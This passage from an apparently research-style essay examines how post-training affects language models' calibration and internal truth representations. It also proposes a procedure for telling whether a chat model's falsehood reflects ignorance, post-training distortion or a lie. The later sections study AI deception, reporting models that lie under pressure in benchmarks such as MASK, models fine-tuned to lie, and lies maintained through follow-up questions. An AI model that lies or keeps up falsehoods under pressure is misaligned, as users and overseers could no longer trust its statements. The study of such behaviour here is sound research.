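Drawing 100 samples for each question takes a lot of compute, so Zollo and colleagues developed a method that needs only one reply to each new question. They first draw two replies to each of many questions and record whether they agree. Then they fit a curve that predicts agreement from a feature of a single reply, such as its token probability or final hidden state. If pairs of replies agree on 70% of questions with a similar score, a new reply with that score gets a confidence of 70%.

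The method estimates how often the model would give the same answer again, so its confidence scores match accuracy only to the extent that this frequency does. If the chat model gives the same false answer in every sample, the confidence score will still be high.

### What survives inside the chat model

Researchers can also look for the missing uncertainty in the chat model's hidden states. They usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from those states.

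Du and colleagues used probes to compare how base and chat models represent truth. They asked each model whether simple statements, such as one placing a city in a country, were true. At one layer, they subtracted the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones to get a "truthfulness direction." The directions from the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B were very similar.

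They then tested whether the base model's direction works in the chat model. In one test, they used a probe based on the direction to classify new statements as true or false from the chat model's states. In another, they tried to reverse the chat model's verdict by adding the direction to its states while it judged a false statement, or subtracting it for a true one. They measured the effect of steering as a share of the largest possible change. If the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false" starts at −0.8 and steering raises it to 0.6, the effect is 1.4 / 1.8, or about 0.78.

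| Statements about | Accuracy, chat model's probe | Accuracy, base model's probe | Steering, chat model's direction | Steering, base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish–English translation | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Element symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
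| Assorted facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's truth direction works about as well as the chat model's own, and results for Mistral 7B were similar. The refusal direction transferred poorly. When the researchers added the chat model's own refusal direction to its states, it refused every harmless request in the test, but adding the base model's refusal direction produced refusals only 8% of the time. Post-training had therefore changed how the model represents refusal while leaving its representation of truth largely intact.

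However, the probe's task was to sort simple, unambiguous statements into true and false. The experiment shows that both models represent the difference between clear truths and clear falsehoods in a similar way. Half-believed answers are a harder case, and the experiment doesn't test whether the chat model still represents 55% confidence differently from 95%.

Du and colleagues also checked whether post-training had altered the models' entropy neurons, which could explain the overconfidence. These units in a model's last layers act somewhat like a temperature, making the output probabilities more or less spread out while hardly affecting the order of the tokens. The researchers took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and picked out the ten with the least effect on the relative scores of tokens. These ten were largely the same in the base and chat models and had similar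 weights.

They conclude that entropy neurons don't explain the difference in confidence. The evidence rules out a large change in which neurons are entropy neurons or in their output weights. But the comparison uses only weights, and a neuron with the same weights can have a different effect if earlier layers activate it more or less strongly. Testing for this would require measuring the neurons' activity on the same questions in both models.

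### Comparing the layers

Luo and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B layer by layer. When both versions chose the same answer, they differed mainly in their final confidence, which suggests that some of the uncertainty disappears late in the network. The uncertainty is therefore most likely to survive in the middle layers when post-training has kept the base model's answer.

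*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found a compatible pattern with probes trained to predict whether an answer is right. The probes were usually best calibrated between layers 16 and 24, and their calibration often got worse towards the end of the network. The study didn't compare base and chat models, though, so this decline could be present before any post-training.

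In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) trained probes at each layer of the base and chat versions of 15 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The probes predicted how much people had disagreed about the answers to general knowledge questions. In both base and chat models, the best probes tracked human disagreement more closely than the output probabilities did. In Gemma 2 9B, the highest correlation with human disagreement was about 0.6 for a probe and 0.32 for a measure based on the output.

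This result may not mean that the model has uncertainty it doesn't express. The researchers trained the probes to predict human disagreement but didn't adjust the output measures to do so, which gave the probes an advantage. Human disagreement also differs from the model's own chance of being right. A model may represent a question as hard for people and still be certain of its answer.

### Does a probe from the base model still work?

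A probe trained on the chat model can find any information that predicts the target, including information that post-training added. A stricter test is to train the probe on the base model and apply it unchanged to the chat model.

The closest evidence on uncertainty comes from a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, described in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026). Supervised fine-tuning damaged a model's ability to say "I don't know", but probes, even those trained on the base model, could still tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. *Honesty Is a Race* reports similar evidence after reinforcement learning, in models that had come to give the same verdict every time.

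These results show that a model's hidden states can still contain a distinction that the model no longer expresses. But they concern whole classes of questions, and the hidden states might only reflect the form of unanswerable questions. Testing whether uncertainty about a particular date or name remains requires answerable questions of the same kind, including some where the base model gave its answer a high probability and others where it gave only a moderate one.

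A probe trained on the base model can also fail on the chat model even though the information remains. *Honesty Is a Race* cites a 2026 finding by Nabi that reinforcement learning with GRPO can rotate the direction that a probe reads. A newly trained probe was as accurate as the old one had been, but the old one was now slightly misaligned. If the old probe fails, a researcher should train a new one before concluding that post-training has erased the information.

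*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well models keep track of information in their prompts. During 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, an Olmo 3 7B model's recall fell from 59% to 51%, while the accuracy of newly trained probes showed no clear trend. The paper warns that this doesn't prove the encoded information stayed the same. In Olmo 2 7B, probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, so post-training can make information easier for a probe to read.

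### What a successful probe leaves unproven

A probe can read information that the chat model doesn't use. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) used probes to detect whether models were calculating from corrupted input. The models' intermediate states contained a clear signal of the corruption, but probes that detected it didn't necessarily predict what the models would do.

Steering provides better evidence that a direction matters, because it changes the model's output. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) added directions associated with confidence in base models to the states of their chat versions. This changed the chat models' stated confidence in all three model families tested. The paper suggests that the chat models may still have a useful confidence signal that they fail to express accurately.

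This is plausible, and it fits Guo and colleagues' finding that training a model to state its confidence greatly improved calibration while leaving its internal representations largely unchanged. But steering shows only that the direction can raise or lower stated confidence. It doesn't show that, without steering, the model's position along that direction was lower for answers it was more likely to get wrong.

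A probe may also add little to the information in the outputs. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared hidden-state probes with several output-based confidence measures. Before rescaling, the probes matched or beat the other measures. After all the measures were rescaled in a simple way using known answers, a linear probe still had the best Brier score, but some output measures were much more competitive on ECE than before. If a rescaled output measure does nearly as well as a probe, most of the uncertainty information was still in the output, just on the wrong scale.

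To show that post-training hid uncertainty the chat model still represents, a researcher could start with questions on which both models prefer the same answer and the chat model is nearly certain. A probe trained on the base model would have to distinguish answers the base model is unsure of from those it is confident in, and then do the same in the chat model without retraining. It would also have to outperform a predictor that sees only the question text, because otherwise it might have learned which topics are hard. Finally, changing the internal state that the probe reads should make the chat model hedge more on the answers the base model is unsure of, but not on the others.

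## How can a falsehood be sorted into ignorance, distortion or lie?

When a chat model states a falsehood, it may never have learned the truth, post-training may have changed what it asserts, or it may be able to give the truth but still say something else, which researchers call lying. To tell these apart, an auditor has to decide what the model believes. Published tests of belief work well for firmly held facts but poorly for half-believed ones.

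### Definitions of lying and honesty

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) counts a false answer as a lie only if the model "knows" the right one. The paper tests this by asking the question in an ordinary way at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token. Chat models get only the question, while base models also get a few worked examples. If the model answers correctly in this test but wrongly in another context, such as after an instruction to lie, the wrong answer counts as a lie.

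This definition excludes errors that come from missing knowledge. It also excludes errors copied from the training text, unless the model demonstrably has the right answer. It doesn't require an intention to deceive, because Pacchiardi and colleagues think it's unclear what intention means for a language model.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition closer to the philosophical one, in which a model lies when it makes a statement $S$ that differs from its belief $B$, intending someone to accept $S$ as true. MASK has 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition such as "the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%". A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. Neutral prompts then ask about the same proposition three times, and yes-or-no propositions get two more indirect questions about related details.

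Another language model reads the answers and records which version of the proposition each one supports. If the neutral answers disagree, MASK records "no belief" and doesn't count a lie. It doesn't measure intention separately, because its situations are designed so that a false statement would plausibly mislead someone.

Among ten well-known models the researchers tested in early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. As a check, the researchers used a follow-up designed to remove the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier reply had been true. Its answers agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases. Developers still use the benchmark. For example, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of around 45% for most of the models it compares and 88.3% for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

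The definitions can classify the same reply differently. If a model believes a falsehood but states the truth under pressure, MASK counts the statement as a lie, while Pacchiardi and colleagues don't, because it is true. Honesty can also mean more than not lying. Yang and colleagues consider a model honest if it answers what it knows and admits what it doesn't, so a model that doesn't know a birthday should say so. MASK would accept a confident guess as honest, provided the model made the same guess under neutral and pressured prompts.

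DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in response to neutral prompts. Under MASK's rule, this inconsistency means the model had no belief about the date and so didn't lie. It still failed Yang and colleagues' standard, because it should have admitted that it didn't know.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) does not attribute beliefs to models. It criticises tests of correctness for treating a confident error the same as one expressed with appropriate doubt. Instead, the researchers set in advance whether the answer should be available to the model, then judge whether its response was appropriate to that condition. This is a sensible way to grade replies, but it can't identify lies, which depend on a gap between statement and belief.

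### Tests that turn degrees into yes or no

A test for lying needs a yes or no on whether the model believes something, but belief comes in degrees. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, describe knowledge as a spectrum and label only its two ends. They take one reply at temperature 0 and five at temperature 0.5. They count the model as lacking the knowledge if the right answer appears in none of the six replies, and as having it if the answer appears in all six. They exclude everything in between.

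Yang and colleagues instead sample several replies to each question and treat the question as known if the share of correct replies reaches a chosen threshold.

To see how sharpening affects these tests, suppose a base model gives the true answer a probability of 55% and a single false answer 45%. Post-training raises the true answer's probability to 95% without adding knowledge. The table shows how often each test would classify the model as knowing or believing the truth. It assumes that replies are independent, that sampling is at temperature 1 unless stated, and that MASK's indirect questions behave like the direct ones.

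| Test | Base model (55%) | Chat model (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pacchiardi and colleagues: one right reply at temperature 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Simhi and colleagues: six right replies out of six | 8% | 99% |
| MASK: five neutral answers that all support the truth | 5% | 77% |
| Yang and colleagues: at least nine right out of ten | 2% | 91% |

The temperature-0 test treats a 55% answer the same as a 95% one, before and after post-training. The other tests usually don't count the base model's 55% answer as a belief, but usually do count the same answer as one in the chat model. The chat model really is more consistent, but here the added consistency came from sharpening. The reverse happens if the false answer has the 55%. Simhi and colleagues' test would then find the truth in none of the six replies 8% of the time in the base model and 99% of the time in the chat model, and so would classify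 the chat model as lacking the knowledge.

MASK's consistency check still serves its main purpose well, which is to keep ordinary randomness from being recorded as a lie. If pressure had no effect in the same example, the pressured reply would be another random draw, and MASK would wrongly record a lie about 3% of the time for the base model and 4% for the chat model.

A stricter version of the score runs each pressure prompt ten times and counts a lie if any reply contradicts the belief. This raises the false alarm rate to 7% for the base model and 31% for the chat model. The chat model has more false alarms because it passes the belief check far more often and still has ten chances to give its less likely answer.

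Ren and colleagues also found that larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often, and they read this as support for the idea that language models have beliefs. Sharpening could produce some of the same pattern, and the models they list had all gone through post-training, so their results can't separate the two explanations. Sharpening probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, the larger model in each family lost less calibration than the smaller one.

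A model can state a falsehood with high certainty whether or not it knows the right answer, so certainty can't distinguish ignorance from distortion or lying either. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes cases in which a model consistently answers correctly under some prompts but gives a wrong answer with high certainty under another.

### Whose belief counts?

The example leaves open whether the model's real degree of belief is 55% or 95%. On one view, the base model records what the network learned, and post-training mostly changes how the network expresses this, so 95% is an exaggeration. On the other view, the chat model has its own degrees of belief, and the base model's 55% is only a prediction about text.

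OpenAI's 2023 announcement, *GPT-4*, says the model's capabilities seemed to come mainly from pretraining and that RLHF didn't improve its exam results. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) adds that the base and RLHF versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. If post-training adds little knowledge, the base model seems the right place to look for what the network has learned.

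But the announcement also describes the training text as a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, and of consistent and self-contradictory statements. A good predictor of such text has to give wrong statements some probability, even when it could distinguish them from correct ones.

### When base probability and belief come apart

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, to find imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that are likely in the training text. Its questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Models that predict the training text better make these errors more often.

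The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models were generally less truthful. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 said only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. When models were scored instead on the probabilities they gave to prepared true and false answers, most did worse than chance.

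Imitation may not explain all of this. Lin and colleagues tested their draft questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, so they may also have selected questions that were hard for other reasons, such as odd wording. They also acknowledged that the methods of the time would make it hard to decide systematically whether a model really "knows" an answer.

Two years later, GPT-4 gave a clearer contrast. Its base version did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, but it improved greatly after RLHF. For example, the RLHF version rejected the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. RLHF left exam performance about the same, so it probably didn't teach the model many facts. More likely, the base model had much of the relevant information but still gave popular errors a high probability because people often write them.

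OpenAI didn't check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions. If it did, post-training may simply have taught the model those answers. Both results also come from models that newer ones have long since surpassed. They still show why a base model can assign a high probability to a myth without believing it.

Supporters of the base-model view can reply that the result helps them. If RLHF brought out knowledge the base model already had, the mistake was to test for it with only one kind of prompt, and a prompt that sets up a reliable speaker might have shown it. TruthfulQA offers only limited support for this reply. Different prompts changed how truthful GPT-3 was, but they didn't significantly change the share of answers that were both true and informative. The benchmark counts "no comment" as truthful, so the prompts may mostly have made the model more evasive.

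The chat-model view also has a weakness, because training can make answers consistent without giving the model any new evidence. Keeling and Street (2024) make a related argument about sampling in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. A user can make a model's answers more consistent by lowering the temperature or sampling only from the most likely tokens, but neither setting changes the model's weights, where any credences would presumably be stored. The resulting consistency therefore can't simply be the model's confidence.

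Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from the full distribution, but post-training undermines this remedy. If it multiplies a model's output scores by 2.5, sampling the chat model at temperature 1 gives the same results as sampling the base model at temperature 0.4. An auditor who wouldn't accept the low-temperature result as the base model's belief has little reason to accept the identical result as the chat model's.

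Supporters of the chat-model view can reasonably reply that people also become more certain without new evidence, and we usually call them overconfident rather than deny that they hold the belief. The chat model's 95% could likewise be a real but badly calibrated credence.

The better description depends on what else the 95% affects. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Use is the most helpful here, because a credence should guide what the model does as well as the answer it prints.

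An auditor could test this by telling the chat model that wrong answers carry a penalty, then raising the penalty until the model declines to answer. If it keeps answering until the penalty is so high that only someone 95% sure should answer, it behaves as if it were 95% sure. If it starts declining when someone 55% sure should, its behaviour still reflects the lower figure. Uniform sharpening wouldn't affect the result, because it doesn't change whether answering or declining is more likely. A trained reluctance to decline would, so the auditor would have to check that the model declines sensibly on other questions.

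Keeling and Street consider it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive, and later work on calibration hasn't settled the question. An auditor can sort most falsehoods without settling it. Whether a falsehood is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, and the speaker is the chat model. The base model is relevant to whether post-training introduced the falsehood.

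Suppose a base model ranks first the answer that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, while its chat model correctly denies this both in neutral conversation and under pressure. If we treated the base model's ranking as the chat model's belief, MASK's definition would absurdly classify every correct denial as a lie.

### A sorting procedure

The auditor first reduces the question to one true and one false answer with similar wording. Both models should get the same plain prompt, with the same worked examples, and start their answers at the same point. Pacchiardi and colleagues give worked examples only to base models, which suits a study of lying within one model but would add a difference between the two models in this comparison. The auditor should also run the chat model in its usual template, because users encounter the falsehood there.

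The next step is to compare rankings as well as samples. A convenient measure is the margin

$$m = \ln \frac{p_T}{p_F},$$

where $p_T$ and $p_F$ are the probabilities of the true and false answers. It is positive if the truth is ahead. The auditor should measure it under several wordings of the question and, for multiple choice, several orders of the options. If the sign changes from one wording to another, the model has no stable preference.

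If only samples are available and the model splits 55–45 between two answers, a majority vote over 101 replies still picks the less likely answer about 16% of the time.

Both models then need recalibrating on similar questions with known answers, for example with a fitted temperature. This doesn't change which answer is ahead, but it makes the margins easier to compare. Suppose a base model prefers the falsehood by 60% to 40%, a log-odds margin of −0.41, and needs no correction. The chat model gives the falsehood 95%, a margin of −2.94, and needs a temperature of 2.5. Dividing its margin by 2.5 gives −1.18. Ordinary overconfidence explains much of the change, but the chat model still leans towards this falsehood more than its general overconfidence would predict.

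For a popular misconception, the calibration questions should be misconceptions too, since base models may be poorly calibrated on them.

If the developers have released intermediate checkpoints, as with Olmo 3, the auditor can repeat the measurement at each stage. If the true answer still ranks above the false one after supervised fine-tuning but drops below it after DPO, the auditor would look for the cause in the preference pairs rather than the example answers. If the order changes back and forth between stages, the two answers are probably nearly tied, and the final order may mean little.

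Finally, the auditor asks the chat model again in a new conversation, with no persona, no opinion from the user and no reason to prefer one answer. Asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation is a poor test. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 maintained its lies in more than 80% of follow-up questions without being told to.

Telling a model to be truthful is no substitute for removing the pressure. Simhi and colleagues added such an instruction to misleading or merely unusual prompts that had led models to make errors. The models then corrected 9% to 51% of the errors where they had the knowledge, depending on the model and prompt, and about 1% to 3% where they lacked it.

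A correction is therefore much stronger evidence than a failure to correct. On TriviaQA, under the mildest prompt, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 19.4% of its wrong answers when it had the knowledge and 1.6% when it didn't. A correction is about 12 times as likely if the model has the knowledge. A failure to correct is only about 1.2 times as likely if the model lacks it, so the auditor learns very little from it.

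If the chat model reasons before it answers, the auditor should read the reasoning too. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, models scored higher on honesty when the reasoning counted as part of the response, because it often revealed knowledge or uncertainty that the final answer left out.

### Four cases

The table applies the procedure to four constructed cases. In each, the chat model originally gives the falsehood a probability of 95%. The base model's figures come from a neutral prompt.

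| Case | Base model, truth | Base model, falsehood | Chat model under neutral questions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models prefer the falsehood | 20% | 80% | Falsehood | Post-training didn't introduce it, and it isn't a lie |
| Only the base model prefers the truth | 80% | 20% | Falsehood | Post-training distortion, with no evidence of a lie |
| The truth returns | 80% | 20% | Truth | Not ignorance, and possibly a lie |
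| Near tie | 48% to 52% | 52% to 48% | Falsehood | Undecided |

**Both models prefer the falsehood.** Post-training made the base model's preferred answer more likely. Raising the base model's probabilities to a power of about 2.1 would produce the same increase. That is less than the 2.5 implied by Kadavath and colleagues' correction, so ordinary sharpening could explain the whole change. The chat model also gives the same answer without pressure to do so, so it isn't contradicting any belief the tests can detect.

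A base model that ranks a myth first may have learned it from its training text, or it may have the information to reject the myth but rank it first because people often repeat it. GPT-4's improvement on TruthfulQA suggests that the latter happens. The auditor could put the question to the base model in a setting where the writer is likely to be accurate, such as a reference work. If the model then ranks the truth above the myth, the error isn't due to ignorance, even though post-training didn't introduce it. If no reasonable prompt has this effect, ignorance is the best explanation.

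If the base model had given the falsehood a probability of only 55% and the chat model asserted it almost every time, the extra confidence would be a distortion from post-training, although the false content came from pretraining.

**Only the base model gives the truth a higher probability than the falsehood.** Sharpening can't cause this, because it doesn't change which answer is more probable. If the chat model still gives the falsehood under every neutral wording, post-training has changed its answer generally, and the auditor can call this a post-training distortion with some confidence. Supporters of one view would say that the chat model now believes something false, and supporters of the other that it no longer expresses what the network learned, but both would agree that the change happened during post-training.

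The evidence doesn't support calling the falsehood a lie, because the chat model doesn't give a different answer in any neutral context, but it doesn't rule one out. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that questioning may not expose a lie that a model keeps up throughout. A model trained to give a false answer in every setting would look the same as one that had lost the fact.

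A model's answers to other questions can help classify a falsehood. Pacchiardi and colleagues fine-tuned models on dialogues in which one character always lied. In that character's role, the models also lied on questions that weren't in the training data. The researchers concluded that the models had learned to lie, and that training hadn't simply overwritten individual facts. If a chat model gives false answers on a whole topic, including facts that post-training is unlikely to have touched, a learned habit is more plausible than many separate losses of memory. A single reversed answer is much weaker evidence of such a habit.

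If the chat model gives the right answer consistently in new, neutral conversations, it hasn't lost the fact. On this evidence, Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition would count the original answer as a lie, but the auditor should rule out more innocent explanations before calling it one.

The original prompt may have confused the model. Simhi and colleagues found that harmless changes to a prompt can do this. After they added a request for factual and precise answers and one worked example, models wrongly answered 4% to 12% of the questions they had consistently answered correctly before. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox, though nothing in the prompt gave it a reason to deceive anyone.

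The model may also be playing a role. In one MASK scenario, a secret service agent has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer included stage directions for posture and voice, and Smith and colleagues doubt that the model took the scenario to be real. When they asked several models directly how plausible the prompts were, most judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. However, the question may have raised the suspicion.

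The prompt may also have changed the model's belief. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They suggest that Gemini may really have updated its belief. If so, anyone who compared its answer with one from another conversation would wrongly conclude that it was lying.

A control prompt can separate deception from confusion. It should keep the same length, persona and setting but remove the reason to deceive. If the chat model gives the falsehood in 60% of replies to the original and 8% of replies to the control, the incentive seems to matter. If the figures are 60% and 55%, something else in the prompt is probably responsible. A large difference is good evidence that the model gives the falsehood because of what the falsehood achieves, although role-play could also produce such a difference.

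Even strong evidence that the chat model lied wouldn't show that post-training made it dishonest. The base model's 80% shows only that the truth was available before post-training. The base model might write the lying character's lines just as readily if given the same scenario as text to continue. To find out, the auditor has to run both models on both the neutral and pressured prompts.

In a **near tie**, the base model puts the truth slightly ahead under some wordings and slightly behind under others. The chat model gives the falsehood 95%, even when asked neutrally. Uniform sharpening is an unlikely explanation, because turning 52% into 95% would require raising the probabilities to a power of about 37. Post-training must have pushed this answer up in some other way, so the chat model's confidence is a distortion.

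The auditor still can't say whether post-training overrode a true answer the network had learned. At the optimum of preference training, the reward advantage required to raise a falsehood to a given probability depends on its probability in the base model. Reaching 95% takes an advantage of $1.6\beta$ if the base model gave the falsehood 80%, and $4.3\beta$ if it gave it 20%. Those histories are clearly different, but in the near tie the advantage is $2.9\beta$ from a start of 52% and $3.0\beta$ from 48%. Almost the same training therefore produces the same chat model, whether the base model gave slightly more probability to the truth or to the falsehood.

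More samples wouldn't help, because they could only show which answer leads under one wording, and the leader changes with the wording. The base model gave nearly 50% to the truth, which is too much to call the case ignorance, but a lead of a few points is too small to count as knowledge that training reversed. The chat model's consistency doesn't help classify the case either, since the training in question produced it.

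A group of such cases can still be informative. Suppose the auditor picks 200 of the base model's near ties, each between a true and a false option, before looking at any of the chat model's answers. If post-training settled them without regard to truth, the chat model should choose the falsehood about 100 times, give or take 14. If it chooses the falsehood 150 times, post-training probably favoured something these false answers have in common, such as sounding more familiar. That would be good evidence of a bias in the training, but it wouldn't show which of the 150 falsehoods the chat model would have avoided without that bias.
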